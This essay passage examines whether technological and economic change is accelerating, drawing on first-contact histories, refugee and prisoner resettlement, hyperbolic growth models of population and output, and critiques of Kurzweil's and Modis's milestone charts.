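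The survivors and their children adapted within a lifetime or two. The geographer Jared Diamond opens *The World Until Yesterday* at Port Moresby airport in 2006, where New Guineans were running the computers and flying the planes. He notes that in 75 years Highlanders had gone through changes that took thousands of years in much of the rest of the world. Some of his friends had been making stone axes a decade before he met them. Diamond also met a young pilot taking his grandfather on his first flight, and the old man looked almost as bewildered as the people in photographs from 1931. People can apparently live alongside a technology for decades and still be shocked when they first use it. The new way of life also brought illnesses, including a growing number of diabetes cases.

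Customs could change much more slowly than tools. *A Measure of Violence*, a study of the Ankave people forty years after contact, describes a valley twelve minutes by helicopter from computers, shops and a health centre. The Ankave still kept their food taboos and male initiations, and feared invisible cannibal witches. An Ankave visitor from the past would have found much of daily life familiar.

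### The Pintupi Nine

In 1984 a Pintupi family of two mothers and seven children, most or all of them teenagers, came out of the Gibson Desert in Western Australia. According to BBC News' *The day the Pintupi Nine entered the modern world*, they had known nothing of cars, clothes or the arrival of Europeans.

The first people they met were a Pintupi man and his son, who were camping away from their settlement. In an extract in Neatorama's *The Pintupi Nine* (2014), Warlimpirrnga, one of the nine, remembers that the campers were "scared out of their wits". The son fired a shotgun into the air, and the two men sped off in their car on a flat tyre. Here the men with the more advanced technology seem to have been at least as frightened as the nine, who carried spears.

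Warlimpirrnga later thought the first white man he saw was a devil, "the colour of clouds at sunrise", as he recalled in *Lost tribe happy in modern world*, a newspaper report reposted by 1Earth Media. His sister Yalti was astonished to hear of water that came out of pipes. Piped water is an old technology, but her family had spent their lives walking between waterholes, so it solved the problem they knew best.

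The family moved to Kiwirrkurra, a settlement where they had relatives who spoke their language. Artlink's *Nomad to TV star in three years* reports that within a few years Walala, another of the brothers, was adapting traditional body and ground designs to canvas, and a television crew filmed him. One of the young men went back to the desert in 1986. When a reporter for The Australian (2014) met two of the sisters thirty years on, they were heavy-set after years of sweet tea, soft drinks and packaged food. One struck the reporter as melancholy, though their mood lifted as they drove back towards the salt lake of their childhood. A journalist's impression of two people is weak evidence about their happiness, but the change in diet did more lasting harm than the fright of 1984.

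### What killed people after contact

None of these accounts describes anyone dying of astonishment. The Highlanders who died were shot, and Ishi died of an infection. The best numerical evidence comes from the Amazon, where many isolated peoples made lasting contact with outsiders during the twentieth century. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics caused more than 11,000 deaths and on average killed about a quarter of the population they struck. Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three-quarters of them.

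The death toll depended heavily on medical care. Hill, who was present within weeks of several first contacts, says that round-the-clock treatment and extra food can bring deaths close to zero. One band of the Ache people in Paraguay lost 1 of its 25 members after contact in 1978, and another lost none of its 35 in 1979. Missionaries cared for the Yora of Peru for up to six months, but when they went on leave, dozens of Yora died within a few weeks. The technological gap hadn't widened in that time. Even where contact with a more technologically advanced society kills people, the number of deaths is a poor guide to the size of the gap.

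### North Korean refugees and released prisoners

More recent cases involve smaller gaps but more people. More than 30,000 North Koreans have settled in South Korea since the 1990s, and the government gives new arrivals a course of about three months on subjects such as bank accounts and cash machines. Many have already lived in China or watched smuggled South Korean television, so the skyline is rarely a complete surprise. English loanwords, job applications and the number of choices often cause more trouble.

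The Korea Hana Foundation, a public body that supports the refugees, surveys them every year. Around 2020, roughly three-quarters said they were satisfied with life in the South, while somewhat fewer than one in five reported discrimination in the past year. The most common reason they gave was their different speech, manners and way of life, while fewer blamed a lack of skills. Researchers also find much more depression and post-traumatic stress among them than among other South Koreans. After hunger, persecution and a dangerous escape, refugees can be lonely or traumatised even if they use cash machines competently.

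Long-term prisoners are more like Urban's time travellers, because they return to their own society after decades of change. Otis Johnson left prison in New York in 2014 after 44 years. In an interview with Al Jazeera, he recalled seeing people in Times Square with wires in their ears and wondering whether everybody had joined the CIA. He found this puzzling and rather funny. His more serious problems were that he was nearly seventy, had lost touch with his family and depended on a charity for housing.

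Release from prison can be deadly, but for reasons other than technological shock. *Release from Prison* (Binswanger et al., 2007) followed about 30,000 people who left prisons in Washington State. In the first two weeks, their risk of death was nearly thirteen times that of comparable residents, and the leading cause was drug overdose. Most of them had been in prison for far less time than Johnson, so little of the technology outside was new to them.

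### Can shock kill?

Sudden emotional stress can occasionally kill people. It triggers a surge of adrenaline and related hormones, which can disturb the heart's rhythm or cause a heart attack in someone whose arteries are already diseased. It can also cause takotsubo syndrome, a sudden weakening of the heart's main pumping chamber that mostly affects older women. Most patients recover within weeks, though a few per cent die in hospital.

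Such deaths are rare. *Sudden Cardiac Death Triggered by an Earthquake* (Leor, Poole and Kloner, 1996) reports that 24 people in Los Angeles County died suddenly of coronary artery disease on 17 January 1994, when an earthquake struck before dawn, compared with a daily average of 4.6 in the week before. That is about 19 extra deaths in a county of some nine million people, or roughly two per million. The number fell below its usual level over the following days, so the earthquake may have killed some people who were already close to death.

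A smartphone doesn't threaten people's lives the way an earthquake does. If Urban's threshold meant literal death for a typical healthy adult, there might never have been a single DPU. He is half joking, and the unit makes more sense if "die" means extreme bewilderment. But then someone has to decide how much bewilderment counts, and Ishi's rapid recovery suggests that the answer would change from one day to the next.

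### Measuring how long people take to cope

A more usable measure would record how long a newcomer takes to learn to live independently. Researchers could list the necessary tasks, such as buying food, crossing town alone, earning a living and getting medical treatment, and count the months until half of a group can do all of them without a guide. They could check the result, which, unlike death, comes in degrees. They would have to record illness, violence and grief separately, since those caused most of the harm in the cases above and have no fixed relation to the technological gap.

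On this measure, Urban's ordering still looks right for European villagers. A farm worker from 1500 could probably have earned a living in 1750 within weeks, once he was used to the local speech. A farm worker from 1750 would find almost no demand for his skills in 2015, and he might need years to learn to read well, handle a bank account and train for a job. This is still a thought experiment, but historians could debate each of these tasks more easily than a prediction that someone would die of shock.

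The people who crossed such gaps can't confirm the estimate. They were contemporaries of the people they met, with different technology and their own histories, not visitors from the past. Most also had a lot of help. Ishi had an interpreter, a doctor, a job and a room in a museum, so even he never quite passed the test of living without guides. The Pintupi Nine had relatives, and North Korean refugees have a government programme. The accounts we have come mainly from those who survived, often decades later and through other people's writing.

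Time to independence would measure the burden that a new way of life places on the people who have to learn it, rather than technological progress itself. Good design can shorten that time even as the underlying technology grows more complicated, since a person can turn on a tap without understanding a waterworks. The time also depends on the direction of the move. Ishi learned to manage in San Francisco within a few years, but few San Franciscans of 1911 could have fed themselves for a winter in his canyon. Researchers could start collecting this measure now for refugees and released prisoners.

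## Have population and output grown at an accelerating rate?

Historians can count people and goods more easily than they can measure shock, though even those counts are rough for most of the past. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman puts gross world product at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. His less technical account for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy gives $741 billion for 1820. On these numbers, output grew by an average of about 0.05% a year before 1820 and 2.3% a year after.

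The earliest figure could be wrong by a factor of ten and the growth rate would still have risen. If output had grown at a constant 2% a year up to 2019, it would have been at its 10,000 BC level in about 1477, when the world already had hundreds of millions of people to feed.

People disagree about whether the growth rate climbed all along as the world economy grew, or jumped a few times and stayed fairly flat in between. They also disagree about whether the rise ended in the twentieth century.

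### How hyperbolic growth works

The best-known model makes the growth rate depend on size:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here y is population or output, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B is how strongly the growth rate depends on y. If B is 0, growth is exponential at the rate s. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles. In general, each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes 2^−B times as long as the last.

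Any B above 0 therefore produces a finite-time singularity, because infinitely many doublings fit into a total time equal to the first doubling time divided by (1 − 2^−B). The same would happen with Urban's units if they kept shrinking by a constant factor.

| B | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Infinitely many doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% as long | forever |
| 0.1 | 93% as long | 15 times the first |
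| 0.55 | 68% as long | 3.2 times the first |
| 1 | 50% as long | twice the first |

Roodman's preferred estimate for world output is 0.55. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so if it followed the formula exactly from then on, the next few doublings would go like this:

| Doubling | Takes | Ends in |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19 years | 2019 |
| Second | 13 years | 2032 |
| Third | 9 years | 2041 |
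| Fourth | 6 years | 2047 |
| Fifth | 4 years | 2051 |
| All the rest | 9 years | 2060 |

Roodman puts the singularity in 2047, thirteen years earlier. His model uses the size of the world economy but doesn't separately account for its recent growth rate. An economy 28 years from the singularity should be growing at about 6.5% a year, but the world economy grew roughly 3% in 2019. Starting from the actual doubling between 2000 and 2019 gives a later date because it includes some of that slow growth. Growth is already too slow even for the later date, which requires more than 5% in 2026, while the world economy is still growing at about 3%.

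### Doomsday, Friday 13 November 2026

The model became famous through a short paper that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* in 1960. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect one player in a game against nature. They suggested that a bigger coalition may play better.

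They fitted the idea to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years and got

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is 1/B, so B is almost exactly 1, and population is inversely proportional to the time left. The decimal .87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, and the fit had a margin of error of about five and a half years either way.

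That date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. According to Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula's schedule in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. When population growth peaked in 1968, the formula required a rate of only 1.7%, less than the actual rate. The required rate rose to 2.1% by 1980 and 3.7% by 2000 while actual growth kept falling, so population eventually fell behind. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

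*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same law from positive feedback, using an approximation that holds only while the feedback is weak. The paper acknowledges that the approximation fails near the singularity. Removing the approximation doesn't avoid the singularity, because the equation then gives even faster growth. The feedback itself has to weaken, and in the twentieth century it did, as richer families had fewer children.

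### From people to ideas to people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic explanation for the pattern and extended the population figures back a million years. He assumed that for most of history extra food led to extra people, so income per person stayed near subsistence. With a fixed amount of land, population could then grow only as fast as technology improved. If everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and useful ideas spread, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, as in the formula with B equal to 1. Roodman cites two of Kremer's estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22.

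The argument depends on a difference between ideas and other goods. Two farmers can't use the same plough at the same time, but they can both use its design. A discovery can therefore raise output everywhere, and a larger population makes more discoveries without having to divide them up.

Kremer also tested the theory without fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. By 1500 the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa, which had started with the most people, was far more densely populated than the Americas, which were far more densely populated than Australia. The theory predicts this order, but there are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

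A small example in Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy shows how the feedback works in a whole economy. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Doubling everything except technology doubles output, much as building a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology as well doubles output again. If each input grows by the previous generation's output, the inputs go from 1 to 2, 6 and 42, and output goes from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764. If technology never improves, output goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

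Standard growth theory rules out the explosion by assumption. In Robert Solow's Nobel-winning model, labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model, which keeps the rest of the economy growing steadily. Roodman shows that if every input both affects output and depends on it, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy typically either explodes or decays. It can explode even if each new idea is harder to find than the last, because a bigger economy can pay for more research. He thinks the steady growth of the leading economies is what needs explaining.

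American output per person has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. Population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so growth in total output has probably slowed. Roodman suggests that the steadiness may be a temporary departure from a longer trend. That is possible, but these two centuries are much better documented than the ten thousand years before them, so if the theory and the American record conflict, it is at least as likely that the theory has left something out.

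### Separate eras

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modeled world output over two million years as a combination of separate exponential modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, rather than applying a single rule to all of history. In this model, the overall growth rate rises when a faster mode overtakes a slower one.

A new mode of growth can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose some activity makes up a millionth of the economy but doubles every fifteen years while the rest stays the same size. It needs twenty doublings, or 300 years, to match the rest, and for most of that time it hardly affects the total. Then it dominates within a few decades. Over a long timescale this looks like a sudden revolution, even though the activity grew at the same rate throughout.

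Hanson found that each growth mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If that happened again, the next mode would double output in days. He thought the evidence for another such jump was weak, and it is, because three modes give only two jumps to extrapolate from. Urban's shrinking Die Progress Units also give too few jumps to extrapolate from.

Decades of steady growth count against hyperbolic growth, but they are what Hanson's model predicts between jumps. Over the long run, the two models may not differ. Roodman points out that if each new era kept arriving sooner and growing faster, the sequence of eras would also reach a singularity.

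### Roodman's alternative histories

Earlier researchers mostly drew a smooth curve through the data and treated the deviations as errors. Roodman wanted a model in which an accident, such as a plague or the early invention of the wheel, affects all later growth. He borrowed the mathematics that economists use to describe share prices. In his model, growth at every instant has one part that depends on the size of the economy and another that is random.

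His 36 observations run from 10,000 BC to 2019. The oldest is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For most dates before 1500 he had estimates of population but not income, so he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. This assumption can get the direction of income changes wrong. Europeans probably became richer after the Black Death because there were fewer of them, but in his series world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400.

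Roodman fitted the model and then simulated thousands of alternative histories. Of those that started in 10,000 BC, some exploded before 3000 BC and others hadn't exploded by AD 5000. For those that started from output in 2019, the median explosion date was 2047, and the chance of never exploding was about 1 in 10^69. That probability holds only if the model is right, so we can infer almost nothing from it about the real odds.

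Roodman's median estimate for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years. The range covers uncertainty about the median, so it doesn't mean the explosion has a 95% chance of happening within those years. It also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of data, which matters a good deal.

| Data | Estimate of B | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BC to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
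| Output from 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Output from 1 million BC, figures every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| An older output series by Brad De Long, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population only, from 10,000 BC | about 0.5 | 2175 |

The preferred series puts the singularity in 2031 if the data end in 2000 and in 2047 if they end in 2019. Nineteen more years of data therefore made the predicted date sixteen years later. If the world were still on the curve, the new data should have shifted the date by less, and the shift could have been in either direction.

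Roodman's own test of the model supports the same conclusion. He fitted the model only to data before a given date, simulated what might come next, and checked where the real figure fell among the simulations. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. The last four figures, all since 1990, were low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implied.

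He doesn't expect infinite output either, because inventions take time to spread and an economy needs energy and natural resources. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated economy began to explode and then collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might shoot up, crash or do both. This claim is much weaker than a forecast for 2047, and the fitted curve's failures undermine it less.

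### How good are the early figures?

Later in 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size. He found very little support for it in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*

His main objection is that nobody knows how fast the world grew before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for the whole period from 10,000 to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he took the population estimates up to 1700 at face value and fitted the formula to them, he got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, but not Kremer's value of 1.

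Garfinkel also looked at archaeological estimates, which use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population. They often show a burst of growth in one region, which archaeologists tend to link to the start of intensive farming there. He thinks the increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution could likewise have been a one-off transition. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, most people were poor and uneducated, and organised research hardly existed. So industrial societies may well have been able to grow faster for reasons that had little to do with their size. Part of the population growth between 1500 and 1800 may also have come from the lucky arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

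Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1. His own estimate of 0.55 is far from proportional growth but still implies a singularity. He also objected that comparing how well curves fit means little without a precise account of the errors, since any curve fits if the error term is large enough. He was open to the idea that growth comes in bursts, and thought it quite possible that all the bursts have already happened.

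The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 are too noisy to show much. He argued that this removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration without supporting the alternative, a model with three separate exponentials. That model has more adjustable parameters, so it ought to fit better, yet it fits the period since 1500 badly. He thinks people take the three eras seriously mainly because of a traditional story about revolutions, which relies on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects.

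One of Christiano's calculations depends on a few uncertain figures, and an error in the population estimate for AD 1 could change its conclusion. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have risen about 13,000-fold before AD 1. With around 200 million people in AD 1, that leaves only about 15,000 in 10,000 BC, compared with the usual estimate of 4 million, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano concedes that if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the earlier increase comes out at about a hundredfold, which is quite plausible without any acceleration.

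Garfinkel answered that a transition that lasted several centuries and spread unevenly between countries wouldn't look like two neat exponentials joined together. This is a fair reply, but it makes his alternative harder to refute. By the end, their views had moved closer. Garfinkel considered the two accounts about equally plausible, and Christiano summed up what history implies about another acceleration as "maybe, maybe not".

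Garfinkel seems right about the period before 1500, for which we can't tell from the data whether growth accelerated gradually or stayed at a flat rate with occasional bursts. But he accepts that growth sped up between 1500 and the mid-twentieth century. If that speedup was a single transition, history provides weaker support for a future explosion in growth, since one transition doesn't imply another.

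### New population estimates

Two studies from 2025 revisited von Foerster's question with newer data. Yakovenko fitted a series of curves to world population from 10,000 BC to 2023. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) assembled 206 population figures and examined how the growth rate changed.

| Period | Yakovenko | Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues |
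|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5500 BC | Exponential | Accelerating |
| 5500 to 3000 BC | Exponential | Exponential |
| 3000 BC to about 1700 | Slowly accelerating | Exponential stretches, with one acceleration from 1500 to 700 BC |
| About 1700 to 1966 | Hyperbolic, pointing to 2030 | Hyperbolic, pointing to 2026 |
| 1966 to 2000 | Still hyperbolic | Slowing |
| After 2000 | Slowing | Slowing |

The studies agree closely about the three centuries after 1700 but hardly at all about the earliest farmers, as we would expect if Garfinkel is right about the data. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues produced their 206 figures by smoothing estimates from many sources, so the figures aren't independent observations. Yakovenko's early figures come from the HYDE database, which Roodman avoided because it fills long gaps between estimates with calculated values. A curve fitted to such figures may partly reflect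 the method used to fill the gaps.

The two studies date the slowdown differently because they are based on different quantities. The growth rate began to fall in the 1960s, but population itself took decades to fall visibly below the curve, as Willms's observation about 1994 also shows.

Both studies also find that hyperbolic growth began around 1700, so von Foerster's curve doesn't describe all of history. Yakovenko estimates that if the slower acceleration before 1700 had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A change around 1700 favours Garfinkel's one-off transition over a single law for twelve thousand years, though that date is rather early for coal to have had much effect on world population.

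Yakovenko's forecast is less convincing. He replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. His curve is nearly symmetrical around the peak, so the steep decline comes largely from the choice of curve. The peak already looks too low. He starts from 8.06 billion people in 2023. If the population grew by around 70 million a year, it would have passed 8.23 billion by about the end of 2025.

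### What changed around 1960?

Growth in world output slowed too, though less than population growth did. On the historian Angus Maddison's figures, output grew by about 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, faster than in any earlier period, and by about 3% a year over the next quarter-century. On Roodman's figures, it doubled from 2000 to 2019, growing by 3.7% a year, helped by rapid growth in China and other poorer countries. This is much faster than growth in 1800, but the growth rate is no longer rising as the hyperbolic model requires.

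In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander offered an explanation based on Kremer's loop. For thousands of years, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. In the twentieth century, families began to have fewer children even though they could afford more, so extra output raised living standards instead of population. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but they couldn't come up with new ideas. Alexander concluded that the world had lost its reliable way of turning wealth into researchers, and that AI might one day restore it.

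He illustrated this with a graph of the economy's doubling time, which falls in a nearly straight line towards zero and then levels off around 1960. The graph exaggerates the bend because it plots time as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the latest decades. Counting back from 2100 instead would squeeze those decades together and make the bend much less striking. The slowdown is visible in Maddison's figures even without the graph, but its date is less exact than "1960" implies.

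Alexander's explanation works well for population but less well for the timing of the slowdown in output. A child born in 1970 couldn't have become a scientist before the 1990s, so a shortage of new minds can't explain why growth fell in the 1970s. The number of researchers also kept rising as more people went to university. Slower population growth reduces output growth directly by adding fewer workers, but the slowdown in productivity after about 1970 needs other explanations.

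Alexander also suggests, following Christiano, that the Industrial Revolution barely affected the long-run trend in total output, and mainly changed whether growth led to more people or higher incomes. Roodman's results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are evidence against this, because three consecutive figures near the top of the simulated range are hard to dismiss as noise.

### Steady growth can't last either

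Hyperbolic growth may have ended in the twentieth century, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that even steady growth of 2% or 3% a year can't last long by historical standards. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

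One objection is that economic value doesn't have to use up matter. People pay for better songs and medicines, and these can improve without using more material. But the objection only works if output per atom could exceed the world's entire current output each year, and it's hard to imagine what goods or services could be worth that much.

Karnofsky concludes that the present is unusual whatever happens next. Growth of 2% a year can't have gone on for many centuries before now and can't continue for another 10,000 years, so anyone who regards it as normal is generalising from a short and strange period. But his argument sets no useful limit on growth over the coming century. Two hundred years of growth at 2% would make the economy about 52 times larger, which breaks no obvious physical law. The growth rate could also fall so slowly over the next thousand years that nobody alive would notice.

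## Do lists of historic milestones show acceleration?

Another way to measure change is to list the most important events in history and measure the time between them. This method needs no estimates of population or output, so a list can begin with the origin of life or even the Big Bang. If the gaps shrink towards the present, change seems to be accelerating. The best-known example is Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, which he presents as evidence for his law of accelerating returns.

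### Kurzweil's countdown

Kurzweil printed the chart in *The Singularity Is Near*, and *The 21st Century Singularity* traces an early version of it to his 2001 essay. Each point is a major event, from the origin of life to the computer. According to Kurzweil's source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by the same amount. The points lie close to a straight line.

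Much of the data came from Modis, the forecaster who fits S-curves. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists 28 milestones and gives their ages in years before 2000. Six are enough to show the pattern.

| Milestone | Age in years | Gap to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
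| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance and printing | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Electricity, cars and modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The gap is usually about half the milestone's age, whether the milestone is decades or millions of years old. If the gap is always the same share of the age, plotting one against the other on two logarithmic axes gives a straight line.

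Kevin Drum, the blogger whose Washington Monthly post prompted Kurzweil's warning against extending the line, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended it to 2005 and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Extending it to any other year would have given the same result. If the gap before the next invention is always half the time since the last one, an invention from two weeks ago should have had a successor one week ago.

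### A straight line without acceleration

In a hypothetical civilisation, exactly one important event happens every thousand years. A chronicler remembers the last two events and, before those, only one event each time the distance into the past doubles. Another chronicler with the same sort of memory writes 36,000 years later.

| Years before writing | Gap to the next listed event | Date if she writes in year 64,000 | Date if she writes in year 100,000 |
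|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 68,000 |
| 16,000 | 8,000 | 48,000 | 84,000 |
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 56,000 | 92,000 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 60,000 | 96,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 62,000 | 98,000 |
| 1,000 | none yet | 63,000 | 99,000 |

Both chroniclers draw the same straight line, and each concludes that history is accelerating towards a climax in her own time. The later chronicler lists no milestones between the years 56,000 and 63,000, a period from which the earlier one listed many.

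Historians could look for this effect by comparing lists written in different centuries. If the acceleration is real, the milestones in lists from 1800 and 2000 should cluster around the same dates. If it comes from memory, the milestones in each list should cluster near the date it was written. Henry Adams's phases of thought are one small example of the second pattern, since he drew them up in 1909 and the last one ends in 1921.

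Even a chronicler with a perfect memory could get the same line by grouping events. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts events into time bins that get wider further back, and in one version of the analysis he replaces the events in each bin with their average date. If we do this to the imaginary civilisation's complete record of 64 events, using bins that double in width, the five oldest averages are 48,500, 24,500, 12,500, 6,500 and 3,500 years ago. The gaps between them halve each time, from 24,000 years to 12,000, 6,000 and 3,000, although the events were evenly spaced.

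### How good are the lists?

Modis acknowledges that only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar had dates for the whole span. The timelines together contained 302 events, which Modis merged into 28 milestones by looking for clusters.

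He merged distant events much more than recent ones. His Renaissance milestone combines the printing press, the European discovery of America and the scientific method, which appeared over roughly two centuries. But he gives the twentieth century three milestones, at 1900, 1950 and 1995. If he had grouped recent events as coarsely, everything from the steam engine to the internet might be a single milestone. Some dates also differ between versions of his list. The 2012 version puts the domestication of fire at 325,000 years ago, and the 2025 version puts it at 700,000. The 2025 version also includes the First World War in a cluster with an average date of 1896.

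The best defence of the chart is that other people's lists give nearly the same curve. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled his own list of about twenty "phase transitions", a term that *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats as another name for Kurzweil's paradigm shifts. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives hyperbolic curves for Modis's list and Panov's. On these curves, the rate of new milestones becomes infinite in 2029 for Modis's list and in 2027 for Panov's.

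This agreement makes it unlikely that one person's taste produced the pattern. But both men were writing in the early 2000s and knew much the same textbook history, so if recent events look more distinct than old ones, they would have looked that way to both. The precise dates are also unreliable. In their appendix, Bellina and colleagues count Modis's ages back from 2020 instead of 2000, which puts the arrival of the internet in 2015. If they fitted the curve to those dates, correcting the error would move its singularity from 2029 to 2009.

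Critics also object to putting galaxies, dinosaurs and computers in one series, since different processes produced them. Modis (2024) replies in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that dropping the first two milestones, the Big Bang and the first stars, hardly changes the fitted curves. That answers the objection to including galaxies, but not the objection to combining dinosaurs with computers. Korotayev (2024) finds in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* that the universe's development slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang, so a single accelerating curve doesn't describe the whole series.

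Modis raised the memory problem himself in 2012. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of the internet. He accepted that fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern. By 2025 he was less worried, because his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and he thinks it unlikely that people have forgotten any event of the highest importance from that period. He seems right about forgetting, but his argument doesn't address the merging, and it leaves him with very few data points.

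### Modis's peak

Modis agrees with Kurzweil that the gaps between milestones have been shrinking, but he expects them to start growing again. Modis (2002) had already concluded in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the rate of change was at its maximum.

His method starts from a definition. The importance of a milestone is the amount of change it brings, multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumes that all his milestones are equally important, so

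change = constant / gap to the next milestone

He then plots change against each milestone's number in the list and fits two curves. One is exponential, and the other is bell-shaped and describes the slope of an S-curve. Both fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

| Milestone | Date on the bell-shaped curve | Date on the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
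| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

The second curve is exponential only when plotted by milestone number. In calendar time it is hyperbolic, because the gaps between milestones keep halving. It predicts a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later.

The five milestones predicted by the exponential curve clearly didn't happen. In an analysis he first prepared for a 2021 symposium, Modis counted no new milestones since the internet. He was judging his own forecast, and someone else might have counted the smartphone, but hardly anyone would find five events since 2009 that each compare with the Industrial Revolution.

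His own curve has been more accurate than the exponential one, though not very accurate. He now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years before his curve's date and fourteen years after the exponential curve's date, though he had named AI as a candidate. He has moved his forecast for the following milestone from 2078 to about 2050–2052.

His dates show no slowdown yet. The gaps between the milestones at 1900, 1950, 1995 and 2023 are still shrinking, from 50 years to 45 to 28. The rate of change falls only in the forecast. Oddly, under his definition, AI's arrival in 2023 instead of 2033 increased the change he attributes to the internet by about a third, though nothing about the internet was different.

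Several of the other S-curves in Modis's 2012 chapter levelled off too soon. He put a temporary ceiling of 33% on internet use outside the United States and the European Union, and expected about a decade of slow growth before another wave. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold before reaching its limit. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023, which includes a graphics processor, had 92 billion. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but it averaged about 2.4% a year over the next decade, compared with about 1.8% in the decade before. These misses are a reason not to trust the peak date in his milestone forecast, which he inferred by the same method, though they don't refute the forecast.

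### Huebner's innovations per head

The physicist Jonathan Huebner counted innovations instead of measuring the gaps between milestones. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. The curve fitted to these rates peaks in 1873 and then falls. American patents per person peaked in 1916.

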